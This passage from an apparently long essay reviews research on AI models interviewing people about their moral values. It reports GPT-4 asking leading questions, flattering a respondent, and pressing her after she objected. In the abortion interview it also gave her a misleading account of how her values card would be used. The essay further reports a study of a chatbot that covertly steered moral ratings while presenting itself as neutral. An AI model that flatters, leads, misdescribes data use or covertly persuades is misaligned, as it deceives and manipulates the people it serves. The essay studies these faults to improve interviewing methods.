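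An interview also needs a way to end. Some designs use a second model to monitor the first and close the conversation, but extra models slow the replies. Geiecke and Jaravel report that one such system, built by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland, had a median wait of six seconds. Geiecke and Jaravel's own platform uses a single model, which sends a fixed code when the interview is over, and the chat window replaces the code with a prepared closing message. A different code ends the interview if the respondent writes something legally or ethically problematic. For interviews about what makes life meaningful, they added a code for answers that might indicate depression, which closed the chat and gave links to mental health services. Interviews about abortion need at least as much care, since a question about a person's own history may concern something they have never told anyone.

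A reasonable stopping rule for values interviews would combine several of these. The interviewer would stop when two answers in a row add nothing to the draft record and the respondent has nothing to add, when the respondent asks to stop, or when the interview reaches a fixed limit. The software should store which condition ended the interview, because a record from someone who gave up after three questions deserves less weight than one from someone who had nothing more to say.

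### How good models are at interviewing

Much of the evidence about AI interviewers comes from social scientists studying politics, careers or daily life rather than moral values. Their studies are still useful here because they test the same skills on more people and with better comparisons.

The clearest result is that people say more when asked follow-up questions. Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned 466 Americans either to a typed interview with GPT-4o about what gives their lives meaning or to a set of open text boxes on the same subject. The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average and the other group 190, even though the researchers had asked the second group to spend about 15 minutes on the main question. Two doctoral students in sociology then independently compared 20 pairs of responses. They found that the interview gave the deeper understanding of the person in 30 of their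 40 judgments, and the text boxes did in only one. But the researchers had paired the responses by length, matching the longest interview with the longest text-box response and so on, so the interviews in the pairs were usually longer. The judgments can't separate the effect of better questions from the effect of more text.

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a web survey at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The researchers randomly assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that probed in different ways or not at all. Some probes asked for elaboration, while others checked whether an answer was relevant, for instance by asking whether someone who had mentioned "space" meant parks or planets. Probing made answers more detailed and informative but made people's experience of the survey slightly worse.

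These findings seem to conflict with those of Cuevas and colleagues, who found little evidence that probes written by a language model produced richer answers. But Cuevas and colleagues compared those probes with fixed follow-ups that a chatbot gave everyone, while people who typed into text boxes in Geiecke and Jaravel's study got no follow-ups. Much of the benefit may come from being asked to say more, whether or not the question fits what the person just said. Researchers could test this for values by giving one group the four probes in fixed wording and another group an interviewer that adapts them. If the records were equally good, the fixed version would be preferable, because everyone would have answered the same questions and the model would have had fewer chances to influence their answers.

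The model interviews less consistently than the length of the answers suggests. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), students in a survey-methods class interviewed one another about democracy, and GPT-4 Turbo interviewed others with the same questionnaire. Two research assistants checked every interviewer turn against the guidelines and counted an average of 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview. The human interviewers often didn't restate what the respondent had said, although they were supposed to, and sometimes suggested answers. The AI reliably restated answers but praised some of them, and it accounted for 88 per cent of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer.

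That last weakness matters most in a values interview, where surprising answers are often the most useful. Wuttke and colleagues had only five AI interviews and six human ones, so the exact percentages mean little. But the same model had followed up well in their earlier tests, which should worry anyone who writes interviewer prompts. The researchers suspect that small changes to the prompt had side effects they didn't notice until they coded the transcripts.

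Asking one question at a time is another instruction that models have trouble following. Geiecke and Jaravel included it in their prompt but acknowledge that the models of the time did not follow it consistently, which matches GPT-4's behavior in the abortion interview.

The evidence on whether people mind being interviewed by a model is mixed. In Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewed group, 43 per cent said they would prefer an AI interviewer in future, 19 per cent preferred a human, and the rest had no preference. Some liked not feeling judged, while one complained that the interview "felt like an interrogation". The students in the smaller study found the AI less interesting than a human interviewer and were less willing to repeat the experience, perhaps because the microphone kept failing.

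Calculating a completion rate requires the number of people who began an interview as well as the number who finished, so a large total, such as the 80,508 interviews Claude conducted for Anthropic, is not enough. Even a good rate among people who already use Claude might not hold for people who avoid chatbots.

### Typing or talking

In a second comparison, Geiecke and Jaravel tested AI models against trained interviewers. Four people who held or were working towards doctorates interviewed respondents either face to face or by typed chat, and AI models interviewed others by typed chat or by voice. Eight doctoral students in sociology graded the transcripts without being told who or what had conducted each interview. They gave every transcript two grades, one relative to what human experts could have achieved by typed chat and one relative to what they could have achieved in person. On both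 scales, 1 means the worst human expert, 3 an average one and 5 the best.

| Interviewer and medium | Average grade against experts using typed chat | Average grade against experts in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, typed chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, typed chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so gaps smaller than about 0.8 could easily be due to chance. The AI's lead over humans in typed chat is that small. So is the gap between its voice interviews and face-to-face human ones, which favours the AI on one scale and the human on the other. The evidence is clearer that human interviewers did much worse by typing than in person, at least when the graders had face-to-face interviews in mind. Matching a human in typed chat is therefore easier than matching one in person. The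 graders also read transcripts rather than listening to recordings, so they could not judge how either kind of interviewer responded to a trembling voice or a long silence.

Respondents also answer differently when they speak. In the class experiment, people gave the AI about 21 tokens per answer when they typed and 63 when they spoke. But only one of the five participants found the recording good enough to rely on, so the figure for speech comes from a single student. Nesta's experience with voice notes also suggests that people say more when they speak. Longer answers are not always better. Wuttke and colleagues observed that speaking encouraged people to think out loud, while typing encouraged them to think before they wrote. A student who watched a classmate type noted, though, that the classmate concentrated so hard on writing good sentences that she didn't elaborate freely.

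Talking and typing are useful at different points in a values interview. Talking probably suits the stories, where an important detail may come out mid-sentence. Typing suits the draft record, which the respondent needs to see and correct word by word.

### Whether the data mean anything

A qualitative researcher could accept all these numbers and still object that an AI interview only looks like an interview. Mario Small and Jessica Calarco, whose book on qualitative methods Geiecke and Jaravel distilled into their prompt, write that the researcher "not only collects the data but also produces the data". The researcher could argue that a human interviewer does this by understanding the person, noticing what they avoid, and asking what someone who has been frightened would think to ask, while a language model produces a likely next question. The transcript may then be long, and sociologists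 may even grade it well, without the interviewer having understood what the respondent was trying to say.

The abortion interview supports this objection somewhat. When the participant mentioned her own pregnancy scare, GPT-4 replied that it must have been a challenging period and asked what she paid attention to when she thought about that time. A human interviewer might well have asked what she had needed someone to say to her then.

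The best reply is that the meaning has to be in the respondent's words, and researchers can test whether it is there. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study in which Chopra and Haaland used AI interviews to ask people why they do or don't invest in the stock market. What people said in the interviews predicted their choices in a follow-up survey eight months later, which empty talk would not have done. A person can also read the transcript afterwards and understand it, as historians understand letters that were not addressed to them.

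This reply answers the charge that the words are meaningless, at least for decisions about money. It doesn't answer the charge that the model missed something, because later readers can't recover answers to questions the interviewer never asked. Values researchers could reduce that loss by having people read a sample of transcripts soon after the interviews, mark places where the model missed a chance to follow up, and ask those respondents the missing questions. The number of marked places would also measure how much the study loses by not using human interviewers.

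### An illustrative instruction

The table below shows how a researcher might put these findings into an instruction for the interviewer model in a typed interview. It is an untested illustration, and its numbers are placeholders that a pilot study should replace.

| Instruction to the model | Reason |
|---|---|
| Open with the situation and question supplied, word for word. | Everyone's first answer then responds to the same wording. |
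| Ask one short question per message. | Models often break this rule, so the software should flag messages with two question marks. |
| Ask what the person pays attention to in similar choices. If they give a rule or slogan, ask what good it makes possible. If they are stuck, ask about a time in their own life, and if none comes to mind, about someone they admire. | These are the four probes from Klingefjord and colleagues, with the fallbacks in order. |
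| If an answer is surprising or unclear, or mentions a personal experience, ask about it before you move on. | The AI interviewer that Wuttke and colleagues tested often failed to do this. |
| Do not suggest answers, and do not praise or criticise what the person says. | Either can change what the person says next. |
| When the person has named two or three things they attend to, describe one new case that might make them add an exception. | Li and colleagues found that people overlook things until they see cases. Keep this case out of later tests. |
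| Ask whether an AI in the same conversation should attend to anything different. | A value that suits a friend may not suit a chatbot. |
| Stop when two answers in a row add nothing new, when the person wants to stop, or after 15 questions. Unless they want to stop, first ask whether anything is missing. | A limit protects the respondent, and the last question gives them a chance to correct the interviewer's focus. |
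| If the person seems distressed or at risk, send the safety code and nothing else. | The software can then show a prepared message with sources of help, as on Geiecke and Jaravel's platform. |
| Draft the record from what the person said, and put their own words beside each line. If you have not found a value, report that. | Respondents can see where each line came from, and the completion rate can reveal failures. |

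Researchers should test the exact wording they plan to use on real people, and test it again after every edit, since even a small change may make a working prompt fail. Li and colleagues tried replacing respondents with language models that played characters, such as a follower of Kant. The interviewing methods ranked in much the same order with simulated respondents as with real people for articles and e-mail addresses, but not for the moral questions.

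## Leading and flattering questions

An interviewer model can follow every step of an interview and still lead or flatter the respondent. It may ask a question that assumes something she hasn't said, or approve of an answer so warmly that she would find it awkward to take back. These faults are easiest to see in a complete conversation, such as GPT-4's interview with the woman who called abortion murder. Klingefjord and colleagues cite that interview as a success because the model got from her slogan to what she attends to when she makes decisions.

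### The abortion interview, message by message

After the fixed opening question, GPT-4 sent the woman ten messages. Six began by thanking her. Five contained a sentence starting "It seems like", which restated her answer in the model's own terms, and GPT-4 never asked whether these restatements were right.

The AI interviewer's first message said that she seemed to "value life as sacred" and to believe in acting on religious teachings, which was close to what she had written. It then asked for a story about a decision "based on these values", which assumed she had made one. She replied with a commandment instead of a story.

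The interviewer asked in its second message about a difficult decision "where your faith guided you". The respondent described a pregnancy scare in college, when her faith had not guided her. Someone more anxious to give the interviewer what it asked for might have looked for a story in which faith had guided her, and the pregnancy scare would never have come up.

GPT-4 replied that she had been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", which she had not said. She said she had been thinking about herself, and she may have felt no conflict until years later. GPT-4 then asked two better questions: what stood out when she looked back, and what she paid attention to when she thought about that time. She answered that she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice.

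In the fourth message, GPT-4 told her that her "faith journey" had clearly been significant, and that part of what she valued was "the process of maturation and reflection". But she had said that she changed her mind, not that she valued changing it. She may have been glad to have reached what she believes is the truth. GPT-4 also expressed this approval right after she had said which side she was now on. It then asked what she attended to in such moments, and whether any "feelings, thoughts, or moments" stood out. Her answer included the remark about how others would feel, and she admitted that she "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions.

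GPT-4's fifth message reversed that admission, telling her that when she makes decisions, "you reflect on the full outcomes of your actions". She may have learned to do so since college, but GPT-4 didn't ask whether she had. It asked whether the things it had listed opened up new possibilities for her and helped her towards the right path. She said they would open up new possibilities if she remembered to look to the Bible, which she said keeps Christians on the right path. She added the Bible herself, but "new possibilities" and "the right path" were GPT-4's phrases.

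In its sixth message, the AI interviewer asked a participant whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, in almost the same words as the question. She had only agreed with two suggestions, but anyone who read her answer alone would take it for a considered statement of what the Bible does for her.

GPT-4 then showed her the card titled "Religious Adherence" and asked whether it was accurate and, if not, what she would change. She wrote "Yes exactly," but added the condition that the user be a Christian. GPT-4 did not add her condition to the card. It told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and asked whether, given that, she was satisfied with it. She said no, and explained again that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. GPT-4 said the purpose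 was to learn how her values might guide ChatGPT's conversations with her, and asked a third time. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value and ended the interview.

GPT-4's reassurance was misleading. The opening message had asked her to help work out how ChatGPT should respond to "questions like this one". The researchers placed her card in a branch of the moral graph that deals with religion, and they intend the graph to guide a model that talks to everyone. So she gave her final, conditional yes after GPT-4 had misdescribed how the researchers would use the card.

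### Five faults and three rewrites

A careful human interviewer would have kept the two open questions in the third message and put much of the rest differently. People who read transcripts can look for five faults, all of which occur in this one:

- A leading premise takes for granted something the respondent has not said, such as that her faith guided a decision or that she was torn.
- An early summary tells the respondent what she values before she has finished working it out. She may then build on the interviewer's version instead of her own.
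- A closed confirmation asks her to say yes to an idea that came from the interviewer, as both questions about the Bible did.
- Praise for content rewards what she said, whereas thanks for her time or her openness do not depend on which side she takes.
- Pressing after dissent means asking for approval again without changing what she objected to.

The table below rewrites three of the messages. The new versions are illustrations that researchers would need to test.

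| What GPT-4 sent | A more careful version |
|---|---|
| Third message: says that she was torn and that it must have been a challenging period, then asks two questions about looking back. | "Thank you for telling me that. What was on your mind when you thought you were pregnant?" |
| Fifth message: lists three things she pays attention to, then asks whether they open up possibilities and help her find the right path. | "You said you think of how others would feel. Which other people do you have in mind?" |
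| Eighth message: says that the card won't guide interactions with all users, then asks whether she is satisfied with it. | "I've added to the card that it applies only when the user is a Christian. What should ChatGPT consider if the girl asking is a Muslim?" |

The second rewrite would probably have changed the record the most. "Others" might have meant the unborn child, the father or her parents, and each would suggest a different value. GPT-4 listed the phrase without following up, and the card left it out.

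### Measuring how often an interviewer leads

Researchers who want to compare two interviewers, or two versions of a prompt, need a number as well as a list of faults. A simple one is the leading-question rate:

leading-question rate = leading questions ÷ all questions the interviewer asked

A leading question makes one answer easier to give than the others, through its wording or its premise. Deciding which questions are leading takes judgment, so the table gives a narrow and a wide count for the abortion interview. The narrow count includes only questions that invite the woman to agree with something GPT-4 had proposed and offer no other answer. The wide count adds every other yes-or-no question and every question that assumes something she had not said. Both counts exclude the fixed opening.

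| Message | Questions | Leading (narrow) | Leading (wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for a personal story | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Asks about a decision her faith guided | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Asks her to look back | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Asks about moments of reflection | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Asks about possibilities and the right path | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Asks about consulting the Bible | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Shows the card | 2 | 0 | 1 |
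| 8. Asks whether she is satisfied | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Asks again | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 10 |

The rate is 40 per cent on the narrow count and 67 per cent on the wide one. Because two careful people could report such different figures for the same interview, a study should publish its counting rule and have at least two people apply it. On the narrow count, all six leading questions were among the last eight of the fifteen. GPT-4 asked fairly open questions while it was gathering material, then started asking leading ones once it had a list to confirm. One interview can't show whether this pattern is general, but it suggests that anyone short of time should read the ends of transcripts first.

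In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) count the interviewer's utterances that suggest a desired answer, embed an assumption or steer the participant. This would include GPT-4's remark that the woman was torn, which a count of questions misses because it was a statement. But a raw count rises with the length of the interview, so a rate is fairer when one interviewer talks more than another. They count supportive remarks separately, which is sensible because an interviewer can be warm without leading, and vice versa.

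Neither measure shows how much the leading questions affected the card. To estimate that, a researcher could trace each line of the card back to the answer it came from and report the share of lines that rest only on answers to leading questions. This share matters because two leading questions whose answers shape the card do more harm than many whose answers the interviewer ignores.

### Why models flatter

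Sycophancy accounts for some of these faults. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main early findings. Perez and colleagues showed in 2023 that dialogue models echoed users' stated views. Sharma and colleagues then found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants, and that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. This preference suggested a cause, since training on people's ratings rewards agreement if they favour replies that agree with them. Such training might encourage remarks about someone's significant faith journey.

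More recent evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Developers usually precede preference training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came in OLMo 3's final stage, which follows preference training and rewards verifiably correct answers. During that stage, its score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 82 to 94 per cent.

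These models have between three and eight billion parameters, and the makers of larger commercial systems may train them differently. The example answers may also include replies from older assistants that companies had trained on human ratings, so human approval could have influenced these models indirectly. Still, researchers shouldn't assume an interviewer is neutral because its developer skipped preference training.

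Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at moral judgments in particular, using 741 saved copies of models from 30 lines of development. In one of their cases, someone bakes cookies with peanuts for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. They supplied the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every model had the same position to defend. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. They measured yielding as follows, averaged over both starting verdicts:

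yielding = P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

The subtraction matters because models often change their verdicts for no reason. At one early point in its training, OLMo 3 changed its verdict 46 per cent of the time after the neutral remark alone. Its yielding score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after its developers added data containing instructions, well before preference training. In most of the other model lines, too, models yielded before preference training, which could then raise or lower the score.

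But later training largely determined which cases a model yielded on. Two models built on the same base could have similar averages but yield on different moral questions. Checking an interviewer on homework and discipline therefore tells a researcher little about how it will behave on abortion. The researcher should check it on that subject too, and again whenever the developer updates the model.

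### Moral and social sycophancy

Early tests mostly measured whether a model would give up a fact or echo an opinion. Newer ones also measure how it treats people who describe their own conduct. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, draws on a Reddit forum where people recount a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains the four behaviors ELEPHANT measures: affirming the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of the situation, and moral sycophancy. Researchers test for moral sycophancy by presenting the same conflict from each person's side and checking whether the model pleases whoever is asking by telling both people they did nothing wrong.

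*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more agreeable or non-committal judgments when answering a user than when evaluating the same conduct independently. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a less obvious form, perspective sycophancy, in which a model excessively mirrors a user's outlook. For example, it may describe a news story from a liberal or conservative angle to match the user's politics without saying it agrees. GPT-4's phrase "faith journey" may be a mild case, since the woman had not used it and it sounds like something a fellow believer would say.

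Scores on these tests don't transfer directly to interviewing. An interviewer is supposed to withhold criticism, even though an adviser who did so might be failing the user. It should also usually let respondents describe a situation in their own way. A model could do well on ELEPHANT by telling people they were wrong, which would make it a bad interviewer. An interviewer should instead be tested for whether it approves of answers or slants its summaries.

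Sycophancy also doesn't explain why GPT-4 pressed the woman after she objected, since a purely sycophantic model would have added her condition at once. GPT-4 may have pressed her because the interview was meant to end with a card she was satisfied with. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) suggests another reason. In tests on moral dilemmas, eight models accommodated views near their own, but only up to a certain distance, which varied by model. GPT-4 went along with the woman's faith until she said that other religions were false, and then began explaining that it respects everyone's beliefs. If AI interviewers generally behave like this, they will flatter respondents whose views are close to the model's and argue with the rest. This bias would be harder to notice than uniform flattery, because an average over all respondents could hide it.

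### What might fix the wording

Researchers have proposed several remedies, but few have tested whether they make questions less leading. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) notes that relatively few studies have examined how AI interviewers behave from moment to moment.

The simplest remedy is for researchers to write some of the questions themselves. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis et al., 2026) presents an interviewing platform that can ask the main questions exactly as the researcher wrote them. The model writes only the follow-ups. Before each one, the platform runs a separate check for signs that the respondent has refused to answer, and moves on to another question if it finds any. In a pilot with 40 students, the platform obtained answers about as relevant and specific as trained human interviewers did. But the pilot did not measure leading, so it shows only that an interview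 can still work with fixed questions. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) found no reports of invented or reordered questions in three studies of AI voice interviewers, which suggests that models can keep to a script.

Fixed main questions alone would not have helped the woman in the abortion interview, because her opening question was already fixed and reasonably neutral, and GPT-4 wrote all the leading ones. Researchers should also fix the wording where a model is most likely to lead, especially when it asks for approval or replies to an objection. The refusal check would also need extending so that the software records a no to a card as a correction, since someone who says no has answered the question.

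A second remedy is to replace praise with neutral acknowledgment, such as "Thank you" or "I see". Instructions alone may not achieve this. Wuttke and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo not to judge answers or take a position on them, but it still told one student that their definition of politics was "quite insightful". The AI accounted for 67 per cent of the violations of this rule across their eleven interviews. One student who watched an interview noted that the AI "adds points to the argument". A safer design would have the software pick each acknowledgment from a short approved list and let the model write only the question. Respondents might find the repetition mechanical, and a pilot could test whether it bothers them.

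Researchers could also require the interviewer to ask everyone for the opposite case: "Can you think of a situation where paying attention to this would be a mistake? If not, that's fine." Wuttke and colleagues' questionnaire similarly asked what was good about Western democracy and then what was bad about it, though they did not compare this with a one-sided version. In the abortion interview, the question might have brought out the restriction to Christians before GPT-4 drafted the card. The respondent mentioned it only because the card happened to provoke her. However, the question could itself lead respondents, since asking for an exception implies that a reasonable person would have one. Researchers could measure this effect by putting the question to a random half of respondents and checking how many exceptions respondents still stand by when they review the record.

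### Using a second model as an auditor

The remedy with the best evidence is to have a second model read the transcripts and mark leading questions. Ivey and colleagues had three people with experience in qualitative research and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same 100 excerpts, half from interviews with people and half from simulated ones. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across five measures of the interviewer's behavior, including leading questions, the experts agreed with one another at 0.62 to 0.70, and the model agreed with their median rating at 0.60 to 0.80. The model was therefore about as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, which makes it useful but far from perfect.

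An auditor's mistakes also distort the rate it reports. Suppose it flags a share *a* of the questions that really are leading and, wrongly, a share *b* of those that are not. If the true rate is *L*, then:

flagged rate = a·L + b·(1 − L), so L = (flagged rate − b) ÷ (a − b)

If people code a sample of questions and find that the auditor catches 80 per cent of the leading ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, a flagged rate of 24 per cent in the main study implies a true rate of 20 per cent. This correction works only if the sample covers the same subject and model as the main study. Using an auditor from a different developer also seems wise, because a model may miss habits it shares. Ivey and colleagues did this, with GPT-5.4 mini as the interviewer and Gemini as the judge.

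An audit after the interview can identify records to discard or repeat, but by then the respondent has already answered the leading question. A live audit could block the question before she sees it, but would slow the conversation. Researchers can also catch problems earlier by testing a prompt on simulated respondents. Ivey and colleagues ran five AI interviewers with 450 people and with simulated participants, and the simulations predicted the interviewers' average behavior well, with correlations of at least 0.74.

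Simulations are less reliable for testing whether an interviewer keeps pressing after someone objects. When a topic made simulated participants uncomfortable, they usually said so, and the interviewer moved on. Real people more often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards, so the interviewer kept probing. The problem persists with newer models. Ivey and colleagues ran InterviewGPT, an interviewer from Wuttke and colleagues' work, on GPT-5.4 mini, and it often repeated itself when an answer seemed insufficient. One person told it that this was "the sixth time you've asked me the same question".

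AI interviewers don't inevitably ask leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026) reports very few leading or suggestive questions from either of two AI interviewers in interviews with 70 professionals about AI and their work. But people have less reason to be defensive when discussing software at work than when discussing abortion, and those interviewers didn't have to get participants to approve a statement of their values.

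### Whether an interviewer should be warm

Many experienced interviewers would object that these remedies make the AI interviewer cold, and that people tell painful things to a listener who seems to understand them. A standard way to show understanding is reflective listening, which means restating what the person has said. Wuttke and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Weidmann and colleagues as evidence that prompting a chatbot for empathy is effective. The woman in the abortion interview told GPT-4 about her pregnancy scare after it had thanked her twice and acknowledged her faith, and she might not have told a curt interviewer.

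The objection is right that interviewers should restate answers. Wuttke and colleagues' guidelines required the interviewer to do this mainly in the respondent's own words and then to ask whether it had understood. GPT-4 did neither consistently with the woman. If it had asked "Have I got that right?" after saying that she reflects on the full outcomes of her actions, she could have explained that she had once failed to do so. She might still have said yes out of acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the question.

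Warmth is safe when it doesn't depend on what the person believes. A sentence passes this test if the interviewer would also send it to someone who had reached the opposite view. "Thank you for telling me that" passes, but "I can tell that your faith journey has been significant" passes only if GPT-4 would have been as appreciative of a woman who had left her church and become pro-choice. Researchers could check this by borrowing ELEPHANT's method of telling each story from both sides. They would give the interviewer pairs of simulated respondents with the same history and opposite conclusions, and compare how warmly it replied to each.

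An interviewer can probably put people at ease without leading them. The professionals in *SparkMe* rated their comfort at about 4.1 out of 5 with both interviewers, though both asked few leading questions. It is less clear how well a model can build the trust that a more painful subject requires. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* concludes that this needs further research.

A Socratic interviewer, however, is supposed to press people. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that some styles of interviewing use leading questions deliberately, so they don't treat fewer leading questions as always better. An interview that tests people's reasons does need some hard questions, but GPT-4 pressed the woman to approve its card, which didn't test her reasons. It could have tested them by asking whether she would accept a chatbot that discouraged Christians from following their faith because a Muslim respondent had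 asked for that. She might have dropped her condition, or defended it by saying that her religion is true and the other is not. Either response would have revealed more than her answer to a third request for approval. Since a challenge like this can also change what she thinks, the record should keep her answers from both before and after it.

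## Measuring whether the interview changes the values it records

An interviewer that never leads or flatters can still change the values it records, because its questions change what the person has in mind. Even if GPT-4 had asked the woman in the abortion interview only open questions, she would have spent several minutes remembering her pregnancy scare in college. Remembering that fear might have made her judge the girl's case more gently than she would have before the interview.

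*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) summarises survey researchers' standard account of why this happens. A person interprets the question, retrieves relevant considerations from memory, weighs them and picks an answer. The political scientist John Zaller compared retrieval to drawing a sample from the considerations that come most easily to mind, and a follow-up question changes that sample.

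The direction of the change can depend on the kind of question. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) discusses one theory that people reason largely to defend themselves to others, so someone who lists reasons with nobody there to object may only become more convinced. But it also cites a 2013 experiment in which people became less extreme after explaining, step by step, how a policy they favoured would work.

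### Before, after, and compared with what

To measure the interview's effect, a researcher needs to ask the same question before and after it, and needs a comparison group. Suppose everyone rates, from 1 to 7, how far they agree that ChatGPT should encourage the girl to talk to someone older before she decides. The researcher randomly assigns half of them to the AI interviewer and asks the other half to write about the question for the same length of time. Then everyone rates it again. The average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.6 in the interviewed group and from 4.0 to 4.3 in the writing group.

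interviewer's effect = (4.6 − 4.0) − (4.3 − 4.0) = 0.3

Without the writing group, the researcher would have attributed the whole 0.6 change to the interviewer, but half of it would have happened if the same people had written about the question instead. Adding a third group that watches an unrelated video lets the researcher divide the change further. If that group's average rises to 4.1, answering twice accounts for 0.1, reflecting in writing for 0.2 and the interviewer for 0.3.

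Researchers should report these differences with a margin of error. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, a study with 50 people in each group would put the interviewer's effect anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. Having an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. Researchers should also report how many people changed their answer and by how much, because an interviewer that moved half its respondents up a point and the other half down a point would have an average effect of zero.

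The first rating can also distort the measurement, because people may stick to it for consistency or start reflecting as soon as they see the question. Researchers can check for this by asking a random part of the sample for a rating only at the end. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so their final ratings are comparable even though one group gave no first rating.

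Values cards need this kind of comparison because nobody has a card before the interview. A model could also draft cards from the writers' paragraphs, and coders who don't know which group a card came from could compare the two sets. If religious duty appeared in 12 per cent of the interview cards and 6 per cent of the writers' cards, the interview would have made a difference. But the comparison couldn't show whether the interviewer had suggested the value or had drawn out one that the writers forgot to mention.

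### A chatbot that tries to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues (2026), tests whether a chatbot designed to persuade can change people's moral judgments. The researchers recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight events were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They discussed four of the events with the persuasive chatbot for five minutes each. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about a harmless topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

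The chatbot tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. Among the 26 people who had events of both kinds, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. The averages for the comparison events stayed at 5.4. Two weeks later, when 47 of the 53 participants rated the events again, the ratings that had started low averaged 4.7 and those that had started high averaged 7.0.

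This chatbot was given instructions that no values interviewer should have, so we can infer little from the size of its effect about a neutral interviewer. Its method is more worrying, because a reader of the transcripts might well have taken it for a Socratic interviewer. Its prompt described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, without judging the user or revealing its aim. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the chatbot that talked about pets, so asking respondents whether an interviewer seemed fair is a poor test of whether it influenced them.

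The study has other limits. The comparison chats were about unrelated topics, so they can't show what five minutes of neutral conversation about the same event would have done. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift in comparison events that had started on the same side of the midpoint, and those ratings hadn't moved right after the chat. But the high ones also fell over the next two weeks, so the chatbot may not account for all of the later difference. Ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation, although the abstract reports that the effect grew stronger over time.

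### A chatbot that does not

Neutral conversations can also have an effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) randomly assigned 200 American adults to talk to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed text the researchers had compiled from the three models' outputs. One at a time, everyone read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. They wrote advice on each and then filled in part of a values questionnaire. Those assigned to an AI talked to it only before writing their advice on the second dilemma. The prompt described the AI as a thinking partner, named no values, and instructed it not to advocate values or recommend a decision.

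The questionnaire asks people how much they resemble various short portraits, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers took the importance people gave to personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the importance they gave to social ones, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition. They then compared changes between groups as in the worked example. Relative to the readers, people moved towards personal concerns by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after talking to Claude and 0.31 after talking to Gemini. By the next dilemma the differences were close to zero.

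The shift was largest just after the conversation, which is when an interviewer usually drafts a values card. Rahman and colleagues warn that a values profile collected then may partly reflect the conversation, and suggest measuring values beforehand, by an independent method, or again after a delay.

An interviewer might have a smaller effect, though. These conversations began with a request for the main things to weigh, so the models supplied considerations, whereas an interviewer asks for them. The people who talked to a model also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on that part of the study, and the comparison group read rather than wrote. The result therefore combines the effect of the conversation with that of extra time and effort.

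Values researchers could borrow a method from the same experiment. It compared each person's advice with the messages that person had received, and with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The second comparison was needed because people who write about the same dilemma will share some vocabulary whatever the model says. The advice shared more words with the person's own conversation, even though the longest copied run averaged only about one and a half content words. In interviews, this method could flag phrases such as "the right path", which the woman in the abortion interview adopted from GPT-4.

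### Giving reasons to a machine or to a text box

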